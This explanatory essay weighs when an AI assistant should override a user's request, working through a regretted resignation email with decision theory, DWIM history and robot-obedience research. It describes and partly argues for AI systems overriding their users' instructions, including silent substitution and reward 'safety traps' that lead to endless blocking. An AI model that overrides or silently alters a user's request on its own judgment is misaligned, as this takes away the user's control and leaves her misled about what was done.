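# When an AI assistant should override a user's request: weighing wrongful override against wrongful compliance

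## The two errors an assistant can make

AI assistants send messages, book travel, edit files and pay bills at people's request, but a request is only a rough guide to what someone wants. People mistype, leave things out, act on false beliefs and sometimes make requests they later take back. An assistant that expects a person to regret a request can carry it out anyway or do something else, and either choice can be wrong. Employers, doctors and programmers faced the same choice before AI assistants existed.

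This problem concerns requests whose downsides fall mainly on the person making them. When an assistant refuses to help someone hurt a third party, its reasons do not depend on what the requester will think later.

### A resignation at 11 pm

Suppose a user has a bad afternoon with her manager. At 11 pm she writes a short resignation email and tells her assistant to send it immediately. The assistant can see the hour, the tone of the email and her earlier correspondence, which doesn't mention leaving. It suspects she will regret sending it. She may well, but she may also have spent a year planning to leave and discussed it only in person.

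A user's *request* is what she has asked the assistant to do. The assistant *overrides* the request if it refuses, alters or delays it without her agreement. She would either stand by the request or retract it, and in either case the assistant can comply or override.

| | She would stand by the request | She would retract the request |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant complies | The email goes out, as she wants | Wrongful compliance: she has resigned and wishes she had not |
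| The assistant overrides | Wrongful override: she meant to resign, and the assistant got in her way | The email does not go out, and she is glad of it |

The assistant chooses whether to override a request, but it can only estimate whether the user would have taken the request back. An assistant that never overrides will never commit a wrongful override, but it will carry out every request that its users would have taken back. One that overrides at the first doubt will wrongly comply less often, but it will override more requests that its users would have stood by. Better information about the user can reduce both errors, but some doubt will usually remain, and then avoiding more of one error means accepting more of the other.

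### What "would have retracted" can mean

The right-hand column depends on a counterfactual, and people use that counterfactual in at least three senses.

She might retract her request if she learned a fact. Suppose her employer pays the annual bonus on Friday, and only to staff who have not given notice. She has forgotten this and would wait a week if someone reminded her. She would still want the same thing, but she would see that she was wrong about how to get it.

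She might retract after calming down, without learning any new fact. This case is harder because it isn't obvious that her view in the morning is the real one and her view in the evening a distortion. Hugh Collins, a labour lawyer, writes on the UK Labour Law Blog (2024) that people under pressure say things they mean at that moment but regret once they have cooled down. An assistant that sides with her morning view is deciding which view should count.

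Or she might change her mind after seeing the result, such as a curt acceptance from her manager or three months without a job offer. A sensible decision can turn out badly, so this kind of regret depends partly on luck.

Whether the assistant made an error can easily depend on which sense we use. Suppose she wakes up calm and still happy to have resigned, then learns about the bonus. Sending the email was wrongful compliance if we take into account the facts she was missing, but it was no error if we only consider what she wants once calm. Suppose instead there is no bonus and she wakes up horrified, but six weeks later she finds a better job and is glad she left. The assistant should have held the email if we judge by her view that morning, but holding it would have been a wrongful override if we judge by the eventual result.

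In actual cases, a person may both calm down and learn new facts before changing their mind. The judgment in *Omar v Epping Forest District Citizens Advice* (2023), published by The National Archives, reviews decades of British disputes over dismissals and resignations made in anger. In one from 1977, an employer dismissed three officers in a rage, then calmed down, found out who was really to blame and tried to take them back. The account leaves open whether he changed his mind because he had calmed down or because he had learned who was to blame.

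British judges apply a narrower test to regretted resignations than any of the three senses. They ask whether a reasonable listener would have taken the words as seriously meant when the employee spoke them. As the law firm Freeths explains in *Interpretation of resignation given "in the heat of the moment"* (2023), later events matter only as evidence of what the person intended at that time, so a change of mind doesn't count. In a 1981 case that the *Omar* judgment discusses, an experienced office manager announced "I am resigning" at the end of a meeting and came back the next day, believing she was staying. The Court of Appeal held that she had resigned. By that standard, a user who means her resignation email at 11 pm and regrets it at 7 am has still resigned, and an assistant that sent it did nothing wrong. But the test settles disputes between an employee and an employer, who needs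 to know whether the job is vacant. An assistant works for the sender, so it has less reason to ignore what she will think in the morning.

The *retraction probability*, written p, is the assistant's estimate of the chance that the person would withdraw the request if they were better informed and had thought it over. It accounts for both the forgotten bonus and the night's sleep. Results affect it only to the extent that someone could have foreseen them at 11 pm, because otherwise the assistant would be held responsible for luck.

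### The forms an override takes

Open refusal often looks like the mildest option. The assistant does not send the email and tells her so. She can then send it herself, which takes a minute if she has her phone but longer if the assistant is her only practical way of sending mail. Omar's manager did something similar. Omar resigned in anger three times in under three weeks, while caring for elderly parents. The first time, his manager told him to calm down and said she would not accept his resignation. The second time, she again said she would not accept it. The third time, his employer held him to it, and he went to a tribunal. His case isn't an exact parallel, since a manager receives a resignation and the assistant's job is to deliver one.

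Altered execution means doing a different version of the task. An assistant might guess that the user would stand by her resignation and take back only the sentence that calls her manager a liar, so it cuts that sentence and sends the rest. If the guess is wrong, her manager has read a different letter from the one she wrote.

If the assistant chooses delay, it holds the email until 8 am. The Employment Appeal Tribunal recommended a similar approach in *Kwik-Fit (GB) Ltd v Lineham* (1992), saying that employers should let a reasonable time pass before treating a resignation made in the heat of the moment as final. Delay does little harm when the exact sending time doesn't matter. But if her notice has to arrive before midnight to count for this month, holding it until morning amounts to refusing.

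Silent substitution is different in kind. The assistant files the email under drafts, or sends a softened one, and lets her believe it did what she asked. She goes to bed thinking she has resigned, and may tell her family or accept another job with a start date that now makes no sense. Any override the assistant does not disclose, including a delay, is a *silent override*.

The assistant does not override her by asking "Do you want this to go tonight?" or by mentioning the bonus and then sending the email. If she told it last month to hold anything she writes after 10 pm, it follows her own instruction by holding this email, though she may now want to cancel that instruction.

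### "Do What I Mean"

Programmers faced a small version of this problem around 1970, when Warren Teitelman added a feature called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean", to the Lisp programming system later known as Interlisp. (He dates it to 1970; Xerox's *1983 Interlisp Reference Manual* gives 1968.) *History of Interlisp*, his 2008 memoir, traces the idea to a night at a teletype whose sticking keys doubled his letters. Any competent Lisp programmer watching would have known what he meant to type, and he saw no reason why the computer should not be able to work it out too.

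When the system did not recognise a name, it ran DWIM instead of stopping with an error. DWIM compared the unknown word with a list of known ones. If the only difference was something small, such as a doubled letter or two swapped letters, it corrected the word, printed a message and carried on. For a weaker match, it proposed a correction and waited for approval. If the user did not reply, it eventually accepted or rejected the correction itself, depending on how close the match was. Teitelman recalls that people would start a computation, go for coffee and return to find it finished, with several corrections made.

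The source text of a later Interlisp manual, in the Xerox PARC archive, describes two modes for DWIM. In CAUTIOUS mode, the default, DWIM asked before making most changes to a user's program. In TRUSTING mode, it made most of them without asking. A user who chose TRUSTING had agreed to those corrections in advance, so they were not overrides in the sense used here.

The manual also makes a confident claim about wrongful override, that "no harm is done" when DWIM guesses wrong. The argument is that an error had already occurred, so the user would have had to step in anyway. She can interrupt the computation, undo the change and make the correction she would have made without DWIM. A footnote makes an exception for wrong guesses that start something destructive, and adds that this had not happened yet. An earlier edition, which survives as Trailing-Edge's *Automatic Error Correction*, makes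 the same argument. Both editions also claim that DWIM "almost never mistakenly corrects an error", and the earlier one bases this on experience with "perhaps fifty different users". Neither gives a count of wrong corrections.

This is a pretty good argument about typing errors, but it depends on DWIM acting only where the literal command had failed, so that there was no working command to replace. It doesn't apply to the resignation email, which works exactly as written.

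Users complained even about DWIM's corrections of typing errors. A note dated 24 October 1978 in the source of the manual records that, "at henry's request", DWIM would now ask before changing upper and lower case in a user's program. Until then, it had made these changes without asking or telling the user. These silent overrides contradict the manual's assurance, about a page earlier, that DWIM always informs the user of what it does.

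A better-known complaint is hacker folklore and may be exaggerated. According to the *DWIM* entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, Teitelman added DWIM to the command interpreter at Xerox's research centre, PARC. A colleague typed `delete *$` to clear out old backup files, whose names ended in a dollar sign. There were none, so DWIM displayed a message that it was interpreting the command as `delete *` and began to delete every file on the disk. He stopped it after it had deleted about half a dozen. If the story is true, obeying the literal command would have done no harm, and the wrong guess clearly fell within the exception in the manual's footnote.

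Programmers who used MacLisp, a rival system, said they wanted "Don't Do What I Didn't Mean" instead, according to Gabriel and Steele's *Evolution of Lisp*. That phrase is a fair description of avoiding wrongful override. The programmers also joked that DWIM stood for "Do What Teitelman Means", because it seemed to fit only his typing mistakes, though Gabriel and Steele do not vouch for that claim.

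### Where the views part

Every view of the problem needs an override threshold, the value p must reach before the assistant should override. Most of the disagreement comes from four questions.

One consideration is how far anyone can trust the assistant's guess. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) formalized the idea behind DWIM. They proved that a robot that works out what its owner wants can do better than one that always obeys, provided that the owner sometimes errs and the robot has the right model of her. With a wrong model it can do worse, so they advise designs that err towards obedience for now. For example, a self-driving car should yield if it is going too fast in the snow and its owner takes over, but it should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. The email lies somewhere between these cases, because the user is an adult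 who made the request on purpose but is perhaps not at her best.

Even if the guess is right and she would have retracted her request, people disagree about whether overriding her wrongs her. Some hold that she suffers an *autonomy harm*, the wrong or loss of having her decision set aside, regardless of how things turn out. Others think she has no complaint if she is grateful in the morning. Soft paternalists allow overriding a person for her own good only when her choice is not truly voluntary, so they have to decide whether a choice made in anger at 11 pm is truly voluntary.

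It also matters whether people can notice and repair each error. If the assistant sends the email, she will soon know about her mistake, but under British law she cannot withdraw notice without her employer's consent. The *Omar* judgment cites an employee who tried to take back his letter before the personnel department had read it, and failed. If the assistant openly refuses, she finds out at once and can send the email herself. If it silently overrides her, she may not find out until a conversation with her manager reveals it, and if she has changed her mind by then, she may never find out.

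Finally, one threshold may not suit everyone. A user who writes a furious resignation every few months and always withdraws it can make the same request, in the same words and at the same hour, as a user who has never sent an email she regretted. Interlisp let each user choose between TRUSTING and CAUTIOUS modes, which worked for programmers who knew how they typed. It is less clear that people know how often they would take back a request made late at night.

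## Setting the threshold by expected cost

One view is that whether wrongful override or wrongful compliance is worse depends on the request. Sending a resignation the user will regret is worse than waiting until morning to send one she meant, but failing to book the last seat on a flight she needs is worse than booking a seat she doesn't want and can cancel for free. On this view, the assistant should estimate how likely each error is and how much harm it would do her, multiply the two to get the expected cost, and choose the option with the lower expected cost.

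This is ordinary decision theory. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, 1999) applies it to software that acts on a guess about what its user wants.

### Four outcomes and two lines

In Horvitz's set-up, a program either acts (A) or does not (¬A), and the user either has a certain goal (G) or does not (¬G). He gives each of the four outcomes a utility, a number from zero to one that measures how good it is. His analysis fits the override problem if "acting" means overriding the request and "having the goal" means that the user would retract it.

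| Utility | Outcome |
|---|---|
| u(A, G) | The assistant overrides, and she would have retracted the request |
| u(A, ¬G) | The assistant overrides, and she would have stood by the request (wrongful override) |
| u(¬A, G) | The assistant complies, and she would have retracted the request (wrongful compliance) |
| u(¬A, ¬G) | The assistant complies, and she would have stood by the request |

The assistant weights the outcomes by the retraction probability p:

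Expected utility of overriding = p × u(A, G) + (1 − p) × u(A, ¬G)

Expected utility of complying = p × u(¬A, G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A, ¬G)

Horvitz plots the expected utility of complying and of overriding as straight lines against p, the probability that the user will retract the request. Complying has the higher expected utility at p = 0, where the user is certain to stand by the request, and overriding has the higher expected utility at p = 1, where the user is certain to retract it. The lines cross at the override threshold, p*. When p is above p*, the assistant does better by overriding.

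Horvitz leaves the algebra to the reader, but it is short. The *cost of wrongful override*, C_o, is how much worse overriding is than complying when she would have stood by the request, or u(¬A, ¬G) − u(A, ¬G). The *cost of wrongful compliance*, C_c, is how much worse complying is than overriding when she would have retracted it, or u(A, G) − u(¬A, G). The lines cross where

p × C_c = (1 − p) × C_o

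The left side is the expected cost of complying and the right side is the expected cost of overriding. Solving for p gives

p* = C_o / (C_o + C_c)

The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other, so the units can be anything. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If wrongful compliance is nine times as bad as wrongful override, the threshold is 0.1.

### The email in numbers

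Suppose wrongful override does 10 points of harm to the user with the resignation email, who meant to resign and now has to wait or send it herself. Suppose wrongful compliance does 40 points of harm, because she has given up a job she wanted to keep and needs her employer's consent to get it back. Neither figure comes from data. The threshold is 10 / (10 + 40) = 0.2, so the assistant should override if it thinks the chance that she would retract the request is more than one in five.

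| Retraction probability | Expected cost of overriding | Expected cost of complying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 4 | Comply |
| 0.2 | 8 | 8 | Either |
| 0.3 | 7 | 12 | Override |

This rule allows many wrongful overrides. At p = 0.3, the assistant should hold the email even though seven out of ten users in her position would have stood by it. Those seven errors are acceptable under the rule because each does only a quarter as much harm as a regretted resignation. Anyone who thinks that holding the email also harms her autonomy would add a fixed amount for that harm to C_o, which raises the threshold.

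C_o also depends on circumstances such as how soon she would discover the override and whether she could undo it. If her notice has to arrive before midnight, C_o for holding it might be 40 rather than 10, which would raise the threshold to 0.5.

### Rare regrets and false alarms

The assistant still needs a value for p. Suppose it uses a detector for requests that people will regret. The detector flags 90% of the requests that users would retract and passes 90% of those they would stand by, and it has flagged the resignation email.

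The value of p depends on the *base rate*, the share of all such requests, flagged or not, that users would retract. Suppose the base rate is 2%. Out of 1,000 requests, users would retract 20 and stand by 980. The detector flags 18 of the 20 and 98 of the 980. Users would retract only 18 of the 116 flagged requests, so p is 15.5%, not 90%. That is below the 20% threshold, so the assistant should send the email.

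The totals also show that the assistant does better by ignoring the detector, even though the detector is right nine times out of ten. If the assistant complies with all 1,000 requests, the 20 regretted ones produce a loss of 800 points. If it overrides every flagged request, the loss is 1,060 points, made up of 980 for 98 wrongful overrides and 80 for the two regretted requests that the detector missed.

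The margin is thin, though. A flagged request would reach the threshold if the base rate were about 2.7%, or if the detector were right about 92.5% of the time. "Such requests" is also vague. If 2% is the rate for all resignation emails, the rate for those written late at night after a bad afternoon could well be higher. At 5%, a flagged request has a 32% chance of retraction (assuming the detector is just as accurate within that group), and the assistant should override. So the decision can depend on which group of requests the assistant compares hers with, and the formula gives no way to choose that group.

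### LookOut

Horvitz built this reasoning into LookOut, a program that ran on top of Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to look at her calendar or schedule an appointment because of it. It used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

LookOut then compared the probability with two thresholds. If the probability was below the lower one, LookOut did nothing. If it was above the higher one, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct, or showed her the whole week if it could not work out the day. If it was between the two, LookOut asked her whether to act. A cautious user could keep LookOut in manual mode and have a red tick appear on its icon whenever it would have acted, so that she could judge its guesses before relying on them.

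Horvitz also says the thresholds should change with the situation. An unwanted calendar window is worse for someone concentrating on another task, so the threshold for acting should be higher. The window is less of a nuisance on a large screen, so the threshold can be lower. It should also be lower for a user in a hurry, who loses more if the program fails to help.

LookOut's training messages also raise a base-rate problem. A classifier that learns from equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant messages will tend to produce probabilities that suit a mailbox where half the messages are relevant. If only 2% are relevant, a score of 90% corresponds to an actual probability of 15.5%, by the same arithmetic as in the email case. Horvitz does not mention a correction for this, but LookOut did keep learning from each user's mail, storing a message as relevant if the user opened the calendar soon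 after reading it.

LookOut acted without being asked, and a wrong guess usually meant that the user had to close a window. An assistant that holds back a resignation email, however, is setting aside an instruction, so C_o is likely to be much larger even though the formula is the same. LookOut's closest descendants are agents that offer help unprompted. *PRISM* (2026) derives the threshold for one such agent, built on a large language model (LLM), from the costs of a false alarm and of missed help.

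### Where the costs could come from

The simplest option is for the designer to supply the utilities. LookOut came with defaults, but users could enter their own utilities or set the thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that a threshold set directly still implies a view about how bad each error is. A user who tells her assistant to hold any email with a 20% chance of regret is treating a regretted email as four times as bad as a needless delay. But few people could say offhand whether their own threshold is 20% or 35%.

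Another option is to infer the figure from people's choices. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, analyse a method for this called *inverse decision theory*. It reverses ordinary decision theory by starting with a person's choices and working out which error costs would make those choices the best ones. Laidlaw and Russell prove that any set of four costs, one for each outcome, affects the decision only through a single number, the threshold. Their expression for it is the one derived above.

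Their main example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. A doctor who minimises expected cost will treat every patient whose probability of a heart attack is above some threshold. An observer who knows the probabilities and sees the doctor treat patients at 12% but not at 8% can infer that the threshold lies between those figures. A threshold of 10%, for example, would mean that the doctor considers a missed heart attack nine times as costly as unnecessary treatment.

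Decisions in clear cases can't show what threshold someone uses. Sensible doctors treat a patient who is certainly having a heart attack and send home one who certainly isn't, whatever their threshold. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can recover the costs from clear cases alone, however many there are. With uncertain cases, the number of decisions needed depends on how common cases near the threshold are. By their formula, if the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, 74 decisions are enough to find the threshold to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the formula gives 738.

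An assistant could apply this to the user's own past decisions about doubtful emails. Suppose she sends most messages at once but saves a message to drafts when the chance that she will regret sending it is above about 20%. Her choices then fit the costs of 10 and 40.

This would be hard in practice. People rarely resign, so most of the evidence would have to come from other messages, where the ratio of costs may differ. The assistant would also need to know how likely regret was in each case. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the observer knows the true distribution of cases, which they acknowledge is rarely so.

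They also assume that people minimise expected cost, although they can relax this a little. Under certain conditions, their method still works for a doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, provided the doctor makes the best use of those. It is less clear how the method would handle a user whose choices imply one threshold at 11 pm and another at 7 am.

Even a perfect estimate would only show how she weighs her own mistakes. When she saves an email to drafts herself, nobody has overruled her, so her choices may understate how bad it is for her when the assistant does it.

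### When the probability is wrong

The formula is only as good as the probability that goes into it, and AI agents tend to be overconfident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports overconfidence with all three methods it tested. It concludes that the agents' confidence is useful for ranking cases but needs recalibration before it can be used as a probability. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in a survey that includes some experiments, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps the agent had taken.

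These studies measured how well agents predict their own success, not a user's regret, so they are only indirect evidence about p. Overconfidence could also make an assistant set p too high, and override too often, if it is too sure it can read the user's mood, or set p too low if it is too sure it has understood her request.

Small errors in p do little damage because they change the decision only near the threshold, where the two options have similar expected costs. If the true value is 0.18 and the assistant estimates 0.22, it wrongly overrides, but the expected cost is 8.2 instead of 7.2. Larger errors can do more damage. If the true value is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.3, the expected cost is 9 instead of 4. An assistant can therefore manage with rough probabilities, but not with errors as large as the ones Kaddour and colleagues found.

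The natural fix is to correct the probability and keep the formula. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) does this for a trained trigger that decides when an agent should make a suggestion. It uses *temperature scaling*, which converts a probability p into its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The method then divides the log-odds by a constant fitted to data and converts the result back into a probability. With the paper's constant of about 3.27, a score of 90% becomes about 66%.

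That trigger acts above 50%, and temperature scaling never moves a score across 50%. The correction matters much more at a threshold of 20%, because the same constant would raise a raw score of about 1% to 20%. An assistant that uses the email threshold would need a constant suited to its own detector, or it could override almost everyone.

Training on real outcomes is a more thorough remedy. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) does this during reinforcement learning, where each attempt at a task ends in a success or failure that the agent can learn from. It reports that even a weak agent's confidence became a reliable early sign of how the attempt would end. Retractions are harder to observe than task outcomes, because nobody finds out whether she would have regretted sending the email if the assistant holds it, and she may never tell the assistant about her regret if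 it sends the email.

### When overriding would not help

Lin and colleagues argue that comparing the probability of failure with a fixed threshold can be a mistake even when the probability is perfectly accurate. An agent's risk of failure only describes what will happen if it carries on, but the decision depends on whether intervening would make things better. They call the difference in expected utility between intervening and carrying on the *intervention advantage*. For example, an agent that has opened the wrong file and an agent that is about to email the wrong person can have the same risk of failure, but the first mistake is easy to reverse and the second may not be. A single threshold is safe if the benefit of intervening always rises with the risk, but they see no reason to expect that of agents in general.

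They take the idea from *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026), in which Zhang, Wan and colleagues tested it in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The researchers could return an agent to an earlier point in a task and try every option from there: letting it continue, handing over to an expert or quitting. Among cases where the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%. The risk score could not separate tasks that an expert could rescue from those already lost.

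Recalibration corrects overconfidence, but it does not help here because it changes the scores without changing their order. When Zhang and colleagues recalibrated an agent's confidence score, its calibration error fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but decisions based on the score got no better.

Training the predictor to estimate how well a handover would turn out, instead of whether the agent would fail, reduced the average shortfall against the best available choice from 0.51 to 0.09. In a live test on 300 new tasks, a controller that had learned from the results of intervening handed over 35% of the tasks, and 45% succeeded. One that relied on the risk of failure handed over 48%, and only 37% succeeded. However, the gains were small on two sets of reasoning problems, and the strongest results all come from ALFWorld.

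Intervening can make results worse even when the failure detector is accurate. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) built a detector that, when shown one failing run and one successful run, could tell which was which about 94% of the time. When they let it interrupt agents, one model's success rate fell by 26 percentage points because the interruptions derailed runs that would have succeeded.

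The same thing can happen with the resignation email. Suppose two users each have a 30% chance of regretting sending it. If the email does not go out, the first will go to bed and reconsider in the morning. The second will notice the email missing from her sent folder and may well send it from her phone. An assistant that overrides whenever the chance of regret exceeds 20% would override both requests, although doing so helps the second user much less.

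The formula allows different thresholds for different users. C_c is how much worse complying is than overriding, not the full cost of a regretted resignation, so it depends on what overriding would achieve. If there is an even chance that the user with the phone sends the email anyway, overriding prevents only half of the regret. Her C_c falls from 40 to 20, and her threshold rises to 10 / (10 + 20), or about 0.33. The assistant should hold the email of the user who would go to bed and send the email of the user with the phone, even though p is 0.3 for both. In Lin and colleagues' terms, the intervention advantage of overriding is p × C_c − (1 − p) × C_o, and the assistant should override when this is above zero.

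Vasudev and colleagues derive a formula of the same form. Intervening raises the success rate if the failure rate is above d / (r + d), where d is the share of would-be successes that intervening ruins and r is the share of would-be failures that it rescues. In a trial of 50 ALFWorld tasks, d was about 56% and r about 12%, which puts the threshold at about 82%. The agent failed about 89% of the time without help, so intervening should have helped. In the full test of 202 tasks, it raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points.

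So the objection works against a fixed threshold, but not against comparing expected costs. The reply makes the assistant's job harder, because it has to estimate what overriding would change for this person and this request. That effect also depends on the form of the override, since a user might reconsider a delayed email overnight but find a way around an open refusal in a minute. Zhang and colleagues could measure such differences by restarting a simulation from the same point, but an assistant can't replay real events to see what the user would have done.

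## The case for acting on what the person would want

The case for more frequent overrides starts from two points: people make mistakes, and an assistant that always complies can do no better than its orders. Milli and colleagues formalized this as a theorem. Their proof is short, and the result depends heavily on its assumptions.

### A person who slips and a robot that watches

In their model, a person supervises a robot (their word for any autonomous system) over many rounds. In each round she orders one of several possible actions, and the robot carries out that action or a different one. Each action has *features*, numbers that describe it, and she has a *weight* for each feature, which measures how much she cares about it. The reward from an action is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. The features of sending a resignation email might include how soon she leaves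 the job and how much pay she loses.

The person and the robot both try to maximize the reward. Only the person knows her weights, but the robot can learn about them from her orders.

A perfectly rational person would always order the action with the highest reward. The person in the model is *noisily rational*, which means that the probability of her ordering an action is proportional to

exp(value of the action / β)

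The number β measures how erratic she is. When it is close to zero she almost always orders the best action, and when it is very large she orders at random. If one of two actions is worth 2 points more than the other, she orders the better one 88% of the time when β is 1 and 73% of the time when β is 2.

*Obedience* is the probability that the robot does what a person orders. The *autonomy advantage* is the extra reward the robot earns, on average, compared with following the person's order. A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so a robot has to disobey sometimes to do better.

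### Why disobedience pays when people slip

The best possible robot never has a negative autonomy advantage (Theorem 1). This robot works out how likely each set of weights is, given all her orders so far, and averages the sets according to their likelihood. Because the reward is a weighted sum, an action's expected reward is what it would earn under those average weights. The robot picks the action with the highest expected reward. The action she orders is always one of the options, so on average the robot cannot do worse than obeying.

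Suppose a user often writes angry emails in the evening. Waiting until morning is always worth 2 points more to her than sending at once, and her β is 2. Over 100 evenings, she tells her assistant to wait about 73 times and to send about 27 times. Eventually the assistant learns from this pattern that she values waiting more, and it then waits every time. That gains her 2 points on about 27 evenings in every 100, or an average of 0.54 points an evening. The assistant does better than it would by following her orders only because it averages out her mistakes, not because it knows more about the emails than she does.

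By Theorem 2, if the robot's estimate settles on the person's true weights, its autonomy advantage approaches the gap between her actual orders and the best possible ones. By then, it follows her orders only when they are the best choice. People who give worse orders have more to gain in the long run because this gap is wider for them.

According to Theorem 3, the best robot always obeys if and only if the person is perfectly rational. If she is, the robot can use each order to rule out every set of weights under which another action would have been better. Her order is the best action under all the weights that remain, so it is also the best under their average, and the robot obeys. Conversely, suppose the best robot always obeys. Its advantage is then always zero. But by Theorem 2, its advantage approaches the gap between her orders and the best ones, provided the robot did not rule out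 her true weights at the start. So the gap must be zero, which means she always orders the best action.

None of this shows how big the gap is. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests with a base rate of 2%, complying with everything lost 800 points. An assistant with perfect knowledge would therefore save an average of 0.8 points per request, and a real one would save less because it would lose points on wrongful overrides.

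### The simulations

Milli and colleagues simulated a person who cared about 10 features and had 10 actions to choose from, with β set to 2. They drew her weights at random at the start of each run and drew new features for the actions in every round. Their robot used *maximum likelihood*, adopting whichever weights made her past orders most probable.

The robot earned more than an obedient one, and its advantage rose towards the maximum. It obeyed less over time, until it followed only the simulated person's best orders. By a rough calculation from these settings, she gives the best order only about half the time, so the robot ends up disobeying about half her orders. Few people are that erratic about requests that matter to them, so the simulation is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

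When the researchers made the person more erratic, the robot's eventual advantage was larger but took longer to develop, because erratic orders are also poorer evidence of what she wants. This result is hard to apply to the resignation email, because the gains come from watching someone make many choices, and most people resign only a few times in their lives.

With so little evidence, the robot's starting assumptions matter. A maximum-likelihood robot follows the first order it receives as long as some set of weights would make that order the best choice. Milli and colleagues call this giving people the "benefit of the doubt" and prove that no other robot that acts on an estimate of her weights is more obedient to the first order. The robot of Theorem 1 may disobey even the first order, because it starts with expectations about what people tend to want. An assistant that starts from the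 base rate of regret among late-night resignations is more like this robot.

### When the model leaves something out

In these results, the robot knows which features the person might care about. Milli and colleagues also tested robots with the wrong list. A robot whose list left out features the person cared about disobeyed too often, and its advantage could be negative, meaning she would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose list included irrelevant features was more obedient than it would have been with the right list, and it still eventually reached the maximum advantage.

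A robot that infers what a person wants from her orders can explain them only by weighing the features on its list of things she might care about. If the list is short, a sensible order may not fit any set of weights, so the robot treats it as a mistake, whereas with a longer list some set of weights can usually account for it. Suppose an assistant's model of a user includes pay, career prospects and her manager's goodwill, but not self-respect. The assistant will see no good reason for her to resign without another job, and the more it learns about her finances, the more certain it will be that she is making a mistake.

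A model can also have the right features and combine them wrongly. Milli and colleagues give an example with three actions whose features are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No set of weights makes the middle action score higher than both others, so the robot never follows an order to take it. A user who wants her letter to be firm but not harsh would have the same trouble with an assistant that could only represent "firmer is better" or "softer is better".

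The robot might also misjudge how erratic she is. This doesn't change how the maximum-likelihood robot ranks actions, because a wrong β scales all the estimated weights by the same factor. It does affect the robot of Theorem 1, which balances her orders against its starting expectations. If that robot overestimates how erratic she is, it gives her orders too little weight.

The model also assumes she knows what she wants, but people are often still finding out. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) tested robots that help someone who is learning from experience which options are good. Robots that ignored this learning were worse than no help in almost every case. Those that modeled the learning incorrectly generally did better, but they could still fail to help.

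Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to detect that its list is too short. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally, then checks how many it would have followed if each had been the first order it received. If the answer isn't nearly all of them, the list is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

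"Should Robots be Obedient?" recommends erring towards obedience for now, although it argues that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders. The recommendation is based on its results for robots whose models of human preferences leave out something the person cares about. Any such model will almost certainly be wrong somewhere. An obedient robot does only as much harm as the person's own mistakes would, while a robot that disobeys because of a gap in its model can do more harm without knowing it.

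The problem is probably smaller for today's language models, which have far more information about why people resign than the simulated robot, which modeled people with about ten numbers. But an assistant can have the general information that people leave jobs to look after a sick parent and still have no information that this user's father is ill.

### Being overruled costs nothing in the model

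The reward in the model depends on the situation, the robot's action and the person's weights. Her order affects the robot's estimate of those weights but not the reward. If the email stays unsent, she gets the same reward whether she asked the assistant to hold it or the assistant ignored her request to send it. C_o therefore includes the harm of a worse result but no autonomy harm.

Suppose instead that every override lowers her score by k points, even when it improves the result. In the example of the angry emails, waiting is worth 2 points more than sending. If k is less than 2, the assistant should still override her once it knows what she values. If k is more than 2, the best assistant sends every email she tells it to send, although 27% of her orders are slips. Theorem 3 then fails, because full obedience can be best for someone who is far from perfectly rational. Theorem 1 still holds,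 because an assistant that takes k into account can always choose to obey, so it never does worse than an obedient one. The theorems can't be used to estimate k, because the model sets it to zero.

Another recent model, *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026), does penalize needless disobedience. A leader proposes actions and a follower obeys or blocks them, as a guide dog does for a blind person. The follower gains a point for blocking a harmful action and loses a point for blocking a harmless one. In the version meant for training AI agents, it also loses a point for obeying a harmful one. The follower always knows which actions are harmful, so it doesn't need a threshold. For an unsure follower, these rewards would give a C_o of 1, a C_c of 2 and a threshold of one in three. Even here, a justified override carries no penalty.

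Their model also has what they call *safety traps*. The follower earns points for preventing harm but none when the leader reaches her goal. If they end up somewhere with no route to the goal, the follower can keep collecting points by blocking one dangerous step after another. If a safe route exists, the leader can escape by insisting on it, because the follower loses points for refusing. An assistant rewarded only for preventing regrets might similarly hold the resignation email every night and be rewarded each time.

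### From guide dogs to resignation emails

Guide dogs are the standard example of good disobedience. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) uses them to argue that AI teammates should be able to disobey too, and that too much compliance can itself be harmful. She describes five steps: the agent keeps a standing goal in view, such as the handler's safety, interprets the immediate instruction, infers the plan behind it, checks whether that plan conflicts with the standing goal or the instruction's goal, and responds to any conflict. It can respond by proposing an alternative, asking for clarification or, if necessary, overriding the instruction. For example, a guide robot might see that the next turn is safe but leads to a crossing the handler can't manage, and suggest another route before they get there.

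Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, also hold that a machine that always does as it is asked is not useful and may be unsafe. They add that machines make mistakes too, so people should be able to overrule some, but not all, of their refusals.

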